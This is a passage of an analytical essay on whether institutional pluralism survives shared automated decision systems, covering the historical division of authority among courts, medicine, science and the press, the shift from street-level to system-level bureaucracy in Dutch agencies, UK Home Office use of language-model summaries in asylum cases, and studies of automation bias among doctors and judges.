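# Automation and the concentration of institutional authority: can pluralism survive shared decision systems?

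## How authority over decisions came to be divided among institutions

Modern societies divide the power to settle questions of fact among many institutions. Doctors decide who is ill, courts decide who is liable, scientific journals decide which findings enter the literature, and editors decide what the public ought to hear about. Each works by its own standards, and they often disagree. Since the late twentieth century, all of them have handed parts of this work to software, and a few companies supply much of that software. Whether independent judgment can survive this change depends partly on how authority was divided before and how well that division worked.

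Epistemic authority is the recognised standing to settle, for others, what is true or what a case requires. In *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, a paper on AI in schools, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace a teacher's authority to assess pupils to training, certification and the pupil's chance to appeal. They argue that people accept such judgments because other experts can review and revise them, so nobody has to believe that teachers are infallible.

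Suppose a warehouse worker in Britain injures her back. Her doctor examines her and signs a note that she is unfit for work. The benefits office applies a different test. An assessor scores what she can still do against a list of activities, and she needs fifteen points to qualify. She gets nine and appeals to a tribunal, whose members do not work for the benefits office and can replace its decision with their own. Meanwhile, a local reporter finds forty claimants with similar stories and publishes their accounts without waiting for the tribunal.

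The worker lives under pluralism, in which several independent bodies hold authority, apply different standards and can contradict one another. They can disagree without any of them being mistaken, since she may be too ill for her job, as the doctor believes, and still score nine. But if one of them has made a mistake, she can turn to another.

A decision system is software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about cases, whether it follows written rules or a trained model. It becomes decision infrastructure when many institutions depend on it, or on a layer beneath it, at the same time, as banks, pension funds and regulators have long relied on the same credit ratings. Li and colleagues add that infrastructure becomes part of practice over years and shapes which judgments people can make at all. If the surgery, the benefits office and the tribunal all came to read the worker's records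 through summaries from one language model, that model would be infrastructure, even though none of the three had given up any formal power. System governance is rule through the design and settings of a decision system rather than through officers judging cases (scholars of public administration write of "system-level bureaucracy"). For example, whoever enters the fifteen-point threshold into the software helps decide thousands of claims without meeting a claimant.

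### Four institutions and their rules

English courts secured their independence through tenure. The Act of Settlement of 1701 provided that judges would hold office during good behaviour, so a king could no longer dismiss a judge for a ruling he disliked. Removal required an address from both Houses of Parliament. Over the following century, judges hardened the rule against hearsay, which generally bars a witness from proving a fact by repeating what somebody else said out of court. Barristers entered the profession through the Inns of Court, the lawyers' own societies. People convicted of serious crimes in England had no general right of appeal until the Criminal Appeal Act of 1907. The Act followed the case of Adolf Beck, whom two juries had convicted of another man's frauds after witnesses misidentified him. Some of the pressure for reform came from outside the legal profession, including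 from the journalist George Sims, who had taken up Beck's case in the *Daily Mail*.

The medical profession controlled who could practise long before it set strict standards for showing that a treatment worked. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick note in *Professional Occupations and Organizations* that its early practitioners, like those of law, academia and the clergy, had much in common with medieval craft guilds. Britain's Medical Act of 1858 set up a single national register and made any medical certificate required by statute invalid unless a registered practitioner had signed it. A new council could strike off a doctor for "infamous conduct in any professional respect". For decades afterwards, doctors still judged treatments largely by experience and reputation. The British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948, became the model for a stricter test. Investigators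 opened sealed envelopes to learn which patients would get the drug, so no doctor could choose them. Medicine has no court of appeal for diagnoses, so a patient who doubts one asks for a second opinion.

Science has no official register of practitioners. Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society of London, founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 and chose its contents himself; from 1752 a committee of the Society voted on the papers. Referees later took over much of the selection. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that their job is to keep out work that current scientific opinion condemns as unsound. This standard can lead scientists to dismiss work in which they find no error. Polanyi recalled a 1947 paper in which Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire transferred up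 to a hundred electron volts of energy to it. Physicists could find no fault with the experiment, but they did not believe the result and ignored it, and Polanyi thought they missed nothing by doing so. An author whom one journal turns away can try another, and errors that get into print remain until somebody publishes a better result.

The press has the loosest rules of the four. The English law that required a licence to print lapsed in 1695, and journalism there has remained open to anyone. Editors wrote their own codes instead. The American Society of Newspaper Editors' 1923 code required papers to correct serious mistakes promptly and completely, and to let people respond before printing unofficial charges against them. Enforcement was mostly left to conscience, though papers could also be sued for libel. Swedish publishers and journalists had gone further in 1916, when they set up a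 press council to hear complaints.

These rules set inconsistent standards of evidence. A reporter may print hearsay that a judge must exclude, and a doctor may treat a patient based on a probability too low for a criminal conviction.

### Why the division might matter

James Madison made the classic case for dividing power in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) He thought written limits on power had proved inadequate, so the branches of government had to restrain one another. To do that, each branch needed "a will of its own", which depended on who appointed its members and who paid them. Judges whose pay depended on the legislature, for example, would be independent in name only. He was willing to exempt judges from popular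 choice because their work requires special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon destroys any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. He wanted to split the legislature, the strongest branch, into houses with different modes of election and "different principles of action". The different principles matter because two houses that reasoned alike would seldom stop each other.

Madison believed that the policy of setting rival interests against one another ran through all human affairs, "private as well as public", which gives some justification for applying his argument to hospitals and newspapers. But he was writing about oppression, and an arrangement that prevents oppression is not necessarily good at finding out what is true.

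Polanyi asked how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle fastest. If they divide the pieces and work separately, few of each helper's pieces will fit together. Giving everyone a complete set is little better than leaving the puzzle to the best member. The helpers should work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that they can all see what to try next whenever someone places a piece. A supervisor who directed every move would limit the group to what the supervisor could do alone. Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment and thought science worked the same way, with authority "established between scientists, not above them".

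Polanyi drew his historical evidence from an episode he had witnessed. In 1945 Britain's University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to help balance research across the country, and the Society's committees drew up lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. The exercise ended a year later with a circular letter to the universities. The letter called for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but this call never reached Polanyi, who was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester. He concluded that no central authority can effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science, though one ineffectual committee is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

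Polanyi worried less than Madison about who pays for an independent institution. Márta Fehér quotes him comparing scholars to judges, whom the King may appoint and pay without harming their independence "so long as the King is under the law". Madison also wanted judges' salaries protected from interference. The disagreement matters for any institution that relies on someone else's funding to stay independent.

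The republic of science that Polanyi defended is also less plural than it first appears, because its many deciders share one broad standard. Each scientist can judge the work of neighbours in adjoining fields, and he held that because these neighbourhoods overlap, uniform standards of merit prevail "all the way from astronomy to medicine". He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but accepted this in order to keep out cranks.

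In *Certain Fundamentals of the Design and Assessment of Social Epistemic Systems* (2020), the philosopher Marko-Luka Zubčić argues that because people lack evidence, reason badly and cling to poor strategies, they may never discover that a norm is bad if they all follow it. If groups follow different norms, some group is more likely to be in a position to notice. Zubčić therefore judges a system by how well it can correct its mistakes. Diversity helps only if the groups interact and the system keeps investigators who currently look redundant. Part of the support for this argument comes from simulations in which the modeller knows the best answers. In a benefits dispute, the parties may disagree about what a good answer would be, so the simulations are a better guide to detecting factual mistakes than to resolving disagreements about fairness.

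The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), traced the boundaries between institutions to contests over jurisdiction, by which he meant the link between a profession and a kind of work. A profession claims a problem by asserting that it can diagnose it, reason about it and treat it, and it presses that claim before the public, in law and in the workplace. Professions compete mainly through abstract knowledge, which allows one to redescribe another's problems as its own. In the United States around 1900, clergy who had counselled unhappy parishioners lost ground to neurologists, who diagnosed nervous disorders, and psychiatrists then displaced the neurologists. On this account, the current division of authority reflects a long and ongoing competition, and the winners do not necessarily judge better than the losers.

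In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods, such as medical care, political office, money and education, call for different principles of distribution. He distinguished monopoly, which is holding most of the good in one sphere, from dominance, which is using that holding to command goods in other spheres. Walzer accepted a fair amount of monopoly. In his view, if one citizen wins political office over another, the two are unequal in politics, but the winner should not get a better doctor or a better school for their children as a result. His example of dominance was Pullman, a company town near Chicago whose owner, a maker of railway cars, governed the people who rented his houses.

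Walzer's critics thought the boundaries between spheres were too poorly defined to serve this purpose. Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, concluded that its central argument failed. He gave the example of medicine, where a society might owe poor people some care without owing them everything that the rich can buy. Walzer replied in the same publication that he had not ruled this out in advance. He insisted that nobody can say how to distribute a good before understanding what it means in a particular society, but allowed that such meanings change. Linda Mullenix, in *The Limits of Complex Equality* (1984), objected that he took too little account of social diversity and offered no clear method for resolving conflict. Her objection has force because, when people disagree about what medical care is for, an appeal to its shared meaning will not tell them who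 should decide. Walzer's distinction between monopoly and dominance survives the criticism better than his account of where each sphere ends.

### Where the division failed

The earlier division of authority had its own faults. Each profession tried to be the only authority in its field, and the 1858 medical register served partly to protect doctors from competition. Walzer tolerates monopoly within a field, but it leaves a patient whom the whole profession has misjudged with little recourse.

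Rulers and churches also overrode the experts. In 1633 the Roman Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the Earth moves, and forced him to recant. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, treat the case as an example of near-total clerical control over knowledge. "Near-total" seems too strong, since Galileo could still publish under another jurisdiction. His last great book was printed in 1638 in Leiden, in the Protestant Netherlands. By contrast, the Soviet government stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years, by Polanyi's count.

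Whole groups were excluded from these institutions. Torkestani and Mansouri observe that the academies of the Enlightenment professed open inquiry but kept women at the margins and gave little credit to the knowledge of colonised peoples. British institutions also excluded women. Elizabeth Garrett got onto the medical register in 1865 through a licence from the Society of Apothecaries, which then changed its rules to close that route. Women could not become barristers or solicitors in England until an Act of 1919 allowed it, and the Royal Society elected its first women fellows in 1945. These bodies were separate and had their own procedures, but for generations they gave women the same answer, and independent institutions do a rejected person little good if they all reject her on the same ground.

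The historian Theodore Porter showed in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that professionals were giving up discretion to calculation long before AI systems existed. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) condenses his explanation, which is that experts can rely on their own judgment when others trust them but retreat to rules when they are under attack. This contradicts the usual account, in which numbers bring experts to power. Nineteenth-century British actuaries were secure enough to resist demands that they spell out their criteria, but American accountants were not. In the 1920s and 1930s, the accountants' leaders argued that figures alone mislead and that investors would do better to rely on professional interpretation. They largely lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator,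 from dictating everything.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways, also came under pressure to justify its decisions. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book, people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. A 1936 flood control act then required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked public competition, sent representatives to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's sampling methods and assumptions about interest rates. They rarely won, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

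Rivalry between agencies did even more damage. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open conflict lasted more than a decade. Officials concluded that only uniform methods could prevent another such conflict, and the Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, supervised the writing of those methods.

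This case should make defenders of pluralism uncomfortable. Two independent bodies had different standards and could contradict each other, and the result was years of deadlock and local politicking. People had sound reasons to want one method. Porter does not think the method alone determined decisions from then on, since people still have to enforce rules and accountants still quietly use judgment in routine calculations. Even so, the agencies gave up some of their autonomy and their traditional ways of planning.

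### Deciders, standards and tools

After the Kings River dispute, the Corps and the Bureau remained separate agencies, but they were losing the freedom to measure a dam's value in different ways. Counting agencies would not reveal this change, so it helps to distinguish three things that can be plural: the bodies that decide, the standards they apply and the tools they use.

Deciders, tools and standards can each be shared or separate, independently of the others. Polanyi's scientists make their own decisions in many laboratories but, if he was right, share one broad standard of merit. The professions that shut out women decided separately but applied the same rule of exclusion. Two hospital laboratories can run different machines and still share a standard by reporting against the same cut-off. In the injured worker's case, the standards differ but the evidence may be shared. Her doctor,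 the benefits assessor and the tribunal ask different questions about her, yet all three may look at the same hospital scan. If the scan belongs to another patient, they can all reach the wrong decision, even though they are independent and apply different standards.

The harder cases involve tools that, unlike a scanner, have a standard for decisions built into them. In a cost-benefit formula for dams, for example, the choice of interest rate determines how much a harvest thirty years away counts against spending today. An agency that adopts the formula also adopts that choice, perhaps without any official having considered it. If Congress had created two more dam-building agencies and all of them had used the same formula, it would not have gained a second opinion on how to weigh future harvests against present spending.

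## How judgment moves from case officers to system designers

Officials at a dam agency can study each of the few projects they consider a year, even when a formula does the calculations, but a benefits office handles thousands of claims, and software can settle most of them before an official sees them. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that welfare workers, police officers and others who deal directly with the public effectively make policy, because they have so much discretion in applying it. He called them street-level bureaucrats. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis argued that in large public agencies this discretion was passing to the people who design the software.

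They distinguished three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officers meet applicants and decide their cases, and computers at most keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officers fill in fixed electronic forms, and software proposes or makes most of the decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from beginning to end, and most of the staff build, link and maintain it.

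| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computing | Supports officers | Leads the process | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal regime | Open rules, ample discretion | Detailed rules, little discretion | Detailed rules, no discretion for officials, exchange between areas of law |

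The "none" in the last column applies only to routine cases, since an official still steps in when a citizen complains or objects.

### Student grants and traffic fines

Officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department once decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a scholarship, and how much to pay. Most of them knew their applicants, and they sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. When parents were shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, the officials estimated the family's income. But they could also be unfair. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

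The department brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print the officers' decisions. But automating each step forced it to standardise the step before. To print decisions from templates, it had to sort them into categories. The categories let it assess more cases by a standard method, and the method determined what information officers had to collect. By the early 1980s, officers did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed, although they were still formally responsible for the decision.

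The Student Finance Act of 1986 then specified the assessment in detail. A new agency replaced the officers with clerks who typed in students' forms, and the computer calculated the grant and printed the decision. Nobody looked at a case unless the student objected. After another reorganisation began around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear as well.

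Until 1990, several people might consider a Dutch speeding case. A police officer stopped the car and gave the driver a warning or a ticket, depending partly on the impression the driver made. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and could change the amount, drop the case, or take it to a judge, who might consider why the driver was speeding and whether anyone had been in danger.

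In 1990 a new law moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, and a large information system arrived at the same time. Cameras photographed number plates, police staff forwarded the data, and the computers of a new collection agency, the Centraal Justitieel Incassobureau (CJIB), issued the fines. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit now carried the same fine whatever the circumstances. Previously, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this. Drivers could still appeal, though few did, and at first the CJIB left its telephone number off the penalty notices.

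The system is still in place. The Netherlands issued 7,570,861 traffic fines in 2025, and an officer stopped the driver in only 7.8 per cent of these cases (CJIB, *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften*, 2026).

The two histories differ in who removed the officers' discretion. In student grants, computers had narrowed the officers' choices for two decades before the law changed to match. With traffic fines, legislators abolished the individual assessment. A fixed penalty for speeding is a political choice, and the software designers mainly made it cheap to enforce.

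### What the designers decide

Designers gain power where the law is vague. A statute can refer to income or travel costs without saying what they include, but a program needs a definition, and whoever writes the program has to choose one. Bovens and Zouridis mention that designers built a particular reading of the travel-expenses rules into the student finance system, and that an administrative court rejected it. They do not explain the rule or say how often such things happen. Still, the example shows that a designer's mistake matters more than an officer's, because it affects every student to whom the rule applies until somebody challenges it, not just those whose files reach one officer's desk. The same problem occurred on a far larger scale in Australia, where the Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income across fortnights.

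Designers also influence which databases the agencies link. If the student grants system takes its income figures from the tax office, it is efficient for both to define income in the same way, even if legislators had different purposes in mind. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes two chains of linked databases. In the first, when a child is born in the Netherlands, the municipality registers the birth and sends the data to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computers prepare an application for child benefit. Software made 77 per cent of child benefit decisions in 2014. The Bank then notifies another agency, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. In the second, computers settle about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year, and the resulting income figures go into a national database that other agencies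 use to decide who qualifies for help.

These agencies remain legally separate, but an error in one can now affect decisions in the others and can be hard to remove. Zouridis and colleagues found that when an agency withdrew a decision recorded as a code, staff could not delete the code, only add a note that it was wrong. Even IT experts could barely trace the decision rules, because the programs had grown by additions over many years.

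Ministers and senior managers kept formal authority because they had to approve every new application or link, but developers often set the agenda. The CJIB housed a small group of developers in a separate building and let them think up improvements. Their proposals allowed them to steer much of the agency's software development.

Data analysts have discretion too, because their risk scores can determine which cases an official examines. DUO, the agency that now runs Dutch student finance, used such a score to look for students who falsely claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents. The score rose if a student was young, attended vocational education or lived near their parents. According to DataGuidance, a privacy-law news service, the Dutch data protection authority found that these criteria were based on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification.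 Students with high scores faced more checks and home visits. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that DUO mainly targeted students with a migration background and that the government has set aside 80 million euros for compensation. DUO's letter to parliament, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, reports that in October 2024 a court barred DUO from using the evidence from one of these checks.

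The head of department who noticed the student's car had also relied on common sense, but he judged one student at a time. DUO's score applied its designers' hunches to students across the country.

Front-line staff keep some discretion, since they can adjust what they enter to get the result they want. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which concluded that computerisation hides such choices more than it removes them. Agencies may also find that they still need people. *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency shed about a third of the staff who dealt directly with citizens when it introduced a fraud-detection system. After criticism, it had to create new jobs to oversee the system.

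### Equal treatment and its conditions

Bovens and Zouridis thought that automation had brought gains. An official's dislike of an applicant could no longer affect a grant, and students in the same position got the same amount. They cited Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily, a form of automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggested that the screen-level stage might be the worst of the three for the rule of law. If so, keeping an official in charge of a partly automated process may not be a safe compromise.

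Their main worry about the system-level stage was rigidity. A system that ignores a missing road sign treats everyone alike but can still be unjust. They wanted agencies to put their decision trees online so that citizens could check them, and they proposed hardship clauses for special circumstances. The CJIB has had a limited power of this kind since 2025 and can now waive the surcharges on unpaid traffic fines in individual cases. Yet more than a million people still receive reminders with surcharges, and the CJIB itself argues that the surcharge rules must change because case-by-case relief will not solve the problem.

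Bovens and Zouridis did not expect every public service to follow the same path. Laws with an if-then structure, such as "if the parents earn less than this, pay that grant", suited the change because programmers can turn them into decision trees. A law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is much harder to program. Agencies also needed large numbers of similar cases, centralised management, and legal experts and designers backed by managers keen on efficiency. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way. In 2020 Zouridis and colleagues still made no claims about police, social work, schools or courts, though they saw some of the same trends there. They did not examine AI, but predicted that it would eventually replace the software engineers and data analysts too.

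### Language models and open-ended judgment

Users can give a language model a long interview transcript and instructions in ordinary language, and it will produce a summary or a recommendation. This largely removes the need for decision trees and other if-then rules, and governments now use language models in work that depends on weighing evidence.

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, must judge whether asylum seekers' accounts are credible and what dangers they would face if they returned home. It uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one to search country policy information and the other to summarise interviews. The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025 and the summary tool followed in April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a critical report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Both tools generate new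 text, so they can leave out or reframe facts relevant to a claim.

Before the rollout, the Home Office compared caseworkers who had the summaries with a smaller group who did not. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reported that caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent, and that a sample of decisions showed no difference in quality. But specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot did not test how well caseworkers decide when some summaries are flawed.

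Caseworkers now get nearly all summaries unchecked. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists reviewed 203 summaries between April and July 2026, about 0.3 per cent of the estimated total, and that 22 per cent of those failed the first review. The pilot's figure was 9 per cent, but the reviewers may have used different criteria, so the summaries have not necessarily got worse.

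The tool's designers made choices much like those of the Dutch programmers. For the pilot, they left out references to the relevant parts of the interview transcript because these would have made the tool more complex. Someone also had to decide what counts as a failed summary. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that reviewers score whether a summary omits the most important facts, but that a low score on this criterion cannot make it fail. It fails only if it is factually inconsistent or useless for getting oriented in the case. A summary that accurately described an applicant's journey but omitted her account of torture might therefore pass, unless the reviewer decided that the omission made it useless. The applicant could not point out the omission, because the Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses the tool.

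OpenAI made other choices when it trained the model, and that training affects which parts of a story end up in the summary. The Home Office can rewrite its prompts, which it has refused to publish, but it has less control over the model than the Dutch grants agency had over its own definitions. Political leaders and technical staff can still intervene after a model produces its output. *Why Generative Artificial Intelligence Does Not Survive First Contact with Bureaucracy* (Kuika Watat, Jonathan and Zhang, 2025) found that leaders filtered outputs to suit their strategy and that technical staff adjusted conclusions under pressure.

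The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s were also formally responsible for their decisions. Asylum caseworkers have more left to do than those officers did, since ministers say caseworkers still read every document. The evaluators interviewed eleven caseworkers about the summaries, and none thought the tool had influenced their decisions.

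Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only insofar as caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This goes too far, because a summary that gives caseworkers the outline of a case can also help them read the full transcript faster. However, the evaluators relied on caseworkers' own reports, which are not enough to establish how closely they read the transcripts.

Other agencies also show officials AI output. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whom to bar from working with children in much of the UK, attaches an AI-written summary to every barring referral. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, reported 1,200 cases a month and found no published accuracy figure. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reported that US Department of Veterans Affairs officials said AI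 would not replace the people who process claims, but that a member of Congress said some employees had reported incorrect information from the technology.

These are large, centralised bodies that handle many written files, as the Dutch agencies were. So language models have relaxed one of Bovens and Zouridis's conditions, but these examples still meet the others. Much of teaching, nursing and policing happens face to face, and a tool that summarises documents does not take over that work.

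There is less evidence that models can replace caseworkers in open-ended decisions. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested whether off-the-shelf models could decide which homeless households should get help first. The models reproduced neither the formal points systems nor the judgment of experienced caseworkers. Newer models are much more capable, so this result may be out of date. But caseworkers also use local knowledge that may never appear in a file, and a better model would still lack it.

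Agencies may remove people from the process to save money. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about AI tasks in general, and he wanted strict limits on what unsupervised systems could access.

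## Why professionals come to defer to a shared system

When an agency removes its officials from a process, everyone can see that they have stopped deciding. It is harder to tell whether a professional who reads and signs what a system proposes is still deciding. PYMNTS reported that in 2025 two American judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors. Both judges had full power to reject the drafts.

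Suppose a hospital gives its dermatologists a system that proposes a diagnosis for each referral. A doctor now starts with the system's answer rather than an open question, and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. Checking it properly means doing much of the work the hospital bought the system to save. Agreeing takes one click, but if she disagrees she may have to write down her reasons. If she then turns out to be wrong, the file will show that she overruled a correct answer. A doctor who follows a wrong answer can at least say that her colleagues would have done the same. After several years of mostly agreeing, she has had less practice at diagnosing on her own and feels less sure of herself when she wants to object. She can come to defer to the system this way even if the hospital never told her to and she doesn't think highly of it.

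This problem is local when only one hospital uses the system, but if most hospitals use it, a patient who goes elsewhere for a second opinion may get the same opinion.

The pressure to justify overriding a system is hard to study in a laboratory, because decisions about imaginary patients carry no risk of a lawsuit. Polish job centres offer some evidence from real work. From 2014, their software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, partly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors. Staff may also have left results alone because they thought them right, but they are unlikely to have agreed so often with a score based on a short questionnaire.

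Time pressure does not always increase deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI advice, or about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong advice. That rate was the same under time pressure, though their estimates were less accurate. The sample was too small to support more than a description of these results.

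### Drafting and deciding

In the United States, 81 per cent of doctors used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38 per cent in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. The survey covered 1,692 doctors. The 81 per cent figure is less precise than it looks, because Becker's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* describes it as the share reporting "awareness or use" of AI, which is broader than use alone. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* also gives a different figure for the same year's survey, 72 per cent of 2,051 doctors.

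*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) lists summarising medical research and standards of care as doctors' most common use of AI, ahead of writing discharge instructions and visit notes. Fierce Healthcare reported that 39 per cent of doctors use it this way, up 26 percentage points since the previous survey. A doctor who asks AI to write discharge instructions has already decided to send the patient home, but one who asks it for the current standard of care has handed over part of the decision, even if she then chooses the treatment herself.

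Judges use AI less. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges and got 112 replies. They asked how judges and the people in their chambers used AI tools in judicial work. More than 60 per cent of the judges who replied had used at least one tool, but only 22.4 per cent, or about 25 judges, did so weekly or daily. Because the response rate was low, these figures could be well above the true rates if judges who like AI were more likely to answer.

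Federal judges' chambers used AI most often for legal research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* adds that a third of the judges permitted or encouraged their staff to use AI, while 20 per cent formally prohibited it. Jaitley and her co-authors concluded that AI was not yet a routine part of most judges' decision-making. That seems fair, although a clerk's research shapes which precedents a judge considers.

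Journalists and peer reviewers have also taken up AI. In a 2025 survey of about 1,600 academics by the publisher Frontiers, more than half said they had used it in peer review, most often to help write their reports. In a Reuters Institute survey of 1,004 British journalists, published the same year, 56 per cent said they used AI at work at least once a week. Their most common use of it was transcription, which leaves the journalist to judge what matters in the interview. A peer reviewer's report is much closer to a decision, because the editor relies on it when deciding whether to publish.

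### When the advice is wrong

These surveys count users, but a user may reject everything the system proposes. Researchers test whether people defer when they shouldn't by giving them bad advice. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should have led them to reject it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points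 (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That gap reflects more than automation bias. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so the doctors whose advice contained planted errors both missed useful help and received harmful suggestions. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors using ChatGPT-5.1. The model's recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases each doctor faced. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light rating the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so these doctors resisted one system partly by deferring to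 others. The method would fail on any mistake that all the models shared.

Doctors can also agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it agreed with it 55.8 per cent of the time, and doctors who could not see it made the same mistake 38.8 per cent of the time.

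Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and the remaining 17 points could be due to chance. At least one researcher was affiliated with the assistant's maker, which is a reason to want an independent replication. But the comparison shows that counting doctors who agreed with a wrong answer overstates automation bias, because some cases are hard for both people and software.

Planted errors also make a system look worse than it would be in use. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists did worse with AI than without it in 32 observations, and in 12 of these they had adopted the AI's error. Those 12 are one in ten of the AI's errors, and the total stayed low mainly because the AI was seldom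 wrong.

There is less evidence from working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for traces of a chatbot's assessments in doctors' notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. These comparisons could have missed a few changed decisions, but they would probably have detected wholesale copying.

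### When deference is right

A doctor who overrules a more accurate system also harms patients. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors then saw an answer with cited sources from an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The revealing cases are those in which only the doctor or only the assistant was right at first.

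| | Cases | Doctor finished right | Doctor finished wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, doctor wrong at first | 171 | 110 | 61 |
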